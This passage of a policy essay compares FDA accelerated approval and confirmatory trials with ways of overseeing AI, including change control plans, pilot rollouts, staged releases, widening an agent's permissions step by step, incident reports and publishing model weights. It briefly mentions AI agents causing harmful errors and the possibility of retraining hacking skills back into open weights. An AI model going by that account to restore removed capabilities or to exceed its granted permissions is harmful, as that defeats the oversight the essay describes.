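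In April 2022 Medicare decided to pay for aducanumab, and for similar drugs with only accelerated approval, only when patients took them in a clinical trial. The FDA had set no such limit. *A review of public comments* found that most people who commented on Medicare's proposal thought there was too little evidence of benefit. AJMC (2025) also mentions off-the-books meetings between Biogen and FDA staff, which press reports and a congressional investigation revealed. Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not show whether aducanumab works.

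The inspector general later reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and had concerns about three, which the FDA granted despite doubts among its reviewers or advisers (HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*). Axios (2025) names the three drugs as aducanumab, Makena (a drug to prevent premature birth) and the muscular dystrophy drug that the FDA approved after a trial with twelve patients. The problem is probably less common than three in 24, because the investigators chose ten of the drugs after hearing complaints about them.

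### Why evidence is harder to get after approval

Once a drug is on sale, the marketing ban no longer gives the company a reason to finish its trial, and a bad result would cost it money. Suppose a drug earns $200 million a year and has an even chance of failing its confirmatory trial, which would end its sales. The company can expect to earn $100 million the following year if it finishes the trial on time, but $200 million if it finishes a year late without penalty. The delay is therefore worth $100 million to the company, even if everyone there believes the drug works.

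The trial also becomes harder to run, because few patients will accept a one in two chance of a placebo when their doctor can prescribe the drug. If the trial fails, the regulator has to withdraw a drug that people are using and may believe in. A large trial of Makena showed no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. Edward Cliff, who co-wrote the study of 46 cancer approvals, told AACR that once a drug has been converted to regular approval, it is harder for the FDA to get further trials finished on time or to withdraw the drug.

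An automatic expiry date would reverse the incentive. If the approval in the example lapsed at the deadline, a company that was a year late would earn nothing in that year, instead of an expected $100 million. The European Union's conditional approvals similarly expire after one year unless the regulator renews them. But a good drug could leave the market because its trial was slow to recruit patients. A regulator could reduce that risk by letting existing patients stay on the drug and granting one extension to a company that has met its recruitment targets.

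In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA more power over accelerated approvals but did not give them an expiry date. The agency must now set conditions for the confirmatory trial by the day it approves the drug, and companies must report their progress about every 180 days. The law also made withdrawal quicker, and RAPS reported that the FDA used the new procedure in February 2024 to withdraw approval of the cancer drug Pepaxto.

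The most useful change lets the FDA insist that the confirmatory trial is under way before it approves the drug. The agency says it generally intends to do so in its draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025). The company must have started enrolling patients, set a reasonable completion date and made enough progress to suggest it will meet that date. Where approval would make recruitment especially hard, the agency may require the company to enrol every patient first. It allows exceptions for some rare diseases. The agency had already turned down the drug odronextamab in March 2024 over enrolment in its trials, according to BioSpace's *When Are Confirmatory Trials ‘Underway’?*.

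Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted from accelerated to regular approval. The median wait was 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was running at the time of accelerated approval and 5.6 years if it wasn't. Part of the gap arises because a trial that begins earlier will usually end earlier. Drugs that prolonged life also converted faster, in a median of 2.2 years compared with 3.7 for the others. Large benefits show up sooner in a trial, and a company that expects good results has a strong reason to hurry, so a long delay is weak evidence that the drug is less effective.

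Regular approval can come sooner when the confirmatory trial starts before accelerated approval. In January 2023, the FDA gave accelerated approval to lecanemab, another Alzheimer's drug that removes amyloid. Its confirmatory trial of almost 1,800 patients was already complete and had found that the drug slowed decline by 27 percent. The FDA granted regular approval six months later.

Evidence that arrives late is still useful. *Study finds use of cancer medications declines after withdrawal of accelerated approval* (Craven, 2025) describes research in which doctors prescribed cancer drugs less often after a confirmatory trial failed, even though the drugs remained on sale for other uses. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tracks the FDA's lists, reports that two uses of the cancer drug Tazverik lost their approval in June 2026 after a confirmatory trial found a safety problem.

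### Approving a product's changes in advance

A confirmatory trial is designed for a product that stays the same during testing, but the makers of AI software often want to keep improving it. The December 2022 law also allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the plan is approved, the maker can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan that could affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review.

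Suppose a company sells software that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might let it retrain the software on images from new scanners, provided the new version still finds at least 92 percent of collapsed lungs and wrongly flags no more than 10 percent of healthy lungs. The company would measure both rates on images it never uses for training. Those limits have to stay fixed, or small losses could add up over many updates.

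This largely solves the problem for software with one job, because a test of that job covers most of what an update could damage. It works less well for a general-purpose model. A chatbot's developer can say in advance that it will connect the model to a web browser, but can't list everything people will then be able to do with the model. A plan for such a model could cover stricter filters, such as the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable, and routine retraining followed by a full repeat of the release tests. New kinds of tools or users should require a new application. No plan can bind people who modify a model after downloading its weights.

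### Running the migration on 1 percent of the records

Change control plans and accelerated approval both let everyone use the product immediately, while a pilot limits how many people a mistake can hurt. In the database example, rehearsing on a copy raised the gate's value to 65.5 per proposed plan, but about 1 percent of all proposed plans were harmful and still got through.

Suppose the company now runs each plan that passes on 1 percent of the real records before moving the rest. If harm scales with the share of records, a harmful plan loses 15 in the pilot instead of 1,500. Suppose also that the pilot reveals 80 percent of the remaining harmful plans and raises no false alarms. Then 0.8 percent of proposed plans lose 15 each and 0.2 percent go on to lose 1,500. The gate is worth

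85.5 − 0.008 × 15 − 0.002 × 1,500 − 5 = 77.4

The pilot therefore adds about 11.9 per proposed plan, before subtracting its own cost. Since 86.5 percent of plans reach the pilot, the company comes out ahead if each pilot costs less than about 13.7. If the pilot wrongly stopped about 14 percent of the sound plans, the gain would disappear.

Whether a pilot catches 80 percent of faults depends on how many records each fault affects. If the plan damages 160 records, a random 1 percent sample has about an 80 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it damages only ten, the chance is under 10 percent. The company can improve the odds by deliberately including records in unusual formats, as long as it doesn't then treat the sample as typical.

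The calculation also assumes that the harm appears during the pilot and stays within it. The table changes those assumptions and keeps everything else the same.

| How the harm behaves | Value with the pilot, before its cost |
|---|---|
| It scales with the share of records and shows up at once | 77.4 |
| It spreads, so that 1 percent of the records causes half the full damage | 71.5 |
| It appears only after the company has moved everything | 65.5 |
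| It can't be divided, so the pilot causes all the damage | 65.5 |

Damage spreads if other systems copy the corrupted records before anyone notices. If the fault affects only the year-end accounts, the damage appears too late for a one-week pilot to catch. If a plan erases the only key to an encrypted database, all the harm happens the first time it runs. In the last two cases, the pilot adds nothing to the rehearsal. A trial with 1 percent of users would also miss harms that arise only when many people use a system, like those of Gans's social media algorithm.

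### Staged releases and wider permissions

A developer can release a model to a small group, check for problems and then give more people access. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing the smallest version in February and the largest in November. Between those releases, it looked for misuse and reported no strong evidence of any.

A stage like this can reveal harms too rare to show up in tests before release. If the model in the earlier example handled only 1 percent of its traffic, it would produce about 30 dangerous results a day instead of almost 3,000, still enough to notice if someone is looking. But the early users need to resemble the later ones. Trusted partners won't behave like criminals, and criminals can wait for the full release.

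The developer should also say beforehand what result would stop the next stage. If access widens on a fixed date regardless of the results, the stages only delay the release. Once customers are paying for the model and building products on it, the developer has the same reason as a drug company to avoid bad news. A regulator can counter this by making approval for each stage expire unless the developer reports on that stage. For the same reason, the milestone rewards described earlier give the applicant only a small share at first.

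With an AI agent, a company can widen permissions in steps instead of admitting more users. The online shop might first let its agent suggest which accounts to merge, then merge 120 pairs a night with a backup, and later merge thousands. After 300 typical tasks without a serious error, the agent's true error rate could still be almost 1 percent. That may be good enough for $20 refunds, but letting the agent delete databases on that evidence would be reckless.

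An agent's good record with one permission is little evidence of how it will use the next, since an agent that has safely read thousands of files may never have been able to delete one. The shop should also cut permissions back when the developer replaces the underlying model, because the old model produced the record. Removing permissions is easy in principle, but harder once the shop has let go of the staff who did the work.

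### Incident reports

Drug companies must tell the FDA about injuries and deaths that may be linked to their products, and doctors and patients can report them too. Carpenter and Ezell note that a committee advising the US government on AI has called for a similar system. Several laws on frontier models require incident reports. California, for example, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident.

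Such reports reveal unusual harms better than they reveal an increase in a common one. A doctor who delivers several babies without arms will suspect a cause, but one whose 65-year-old patient has a heart attack while taking Vioxx probably won't, because heart attacks are common at that age. Likewise, a company will notice if an AI agent empties its bank account, but it may not notice that a model has made ordinary phishing emails somewhat more effective. Finding that kind of harm requires comparing people or companies that use the model with similar ones that don't.

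The number of incident reports is hard to interpret without the number of uses. Twenty bad merges in a million is a much better record than twenty in ten thousand. A careless developer may also have few reports because it never looks for problems. A useful report would give the model version, the agent's permissions, the safeguards in place and roughly how many similar tasks went well. It should include near misses, such as a deletion that a backup reversed, because these are more common than disasters and often have the same causes. The approval can state in advance how many incidents of each kind would be grounds for narrowing the agent's permissions or suspending the release.

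### When a release cannot be undone

All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to restrict or stop the product's use, which is no longer possible once a model's weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights on 4 November. During those twelve days, Moonshot could still have responded to evidence of a problem by changing the model or taking it down. Now it can publish a safer version, but people who have downloaded the old one can keep using it.

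Moonshot built a precaution into the model's weights, so every copy has it. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can try to train the missing skills back in.

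Publishing a model's weights also has benefits that hosting can't match, because researchers can examine the weights and no company or government can cut off users overnight, as happened with Fable. But people could learn most of what they learn about a model's dangers in its first months while the developer still hosts it. Outside testers can even be given the weights under controlled conditions to measure how much hacking ability they can restore by retraining the model. A regulator could therefore treat publication as a separate decision that requires its own evidence, including the result of that test and a report on the hosted stage.

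How long a company should wait before publishing a model's weights depends partly on what other models are available. Waiting a year would achieve little if another company were about to publish an equally capable model. If the model is well ahead of anything people can download, a few more months may give software makers time to fix the flaws it can find. Software makers can still use problems discovered after publication to decide what to fix, but the company can no longer keep the model from attackers.
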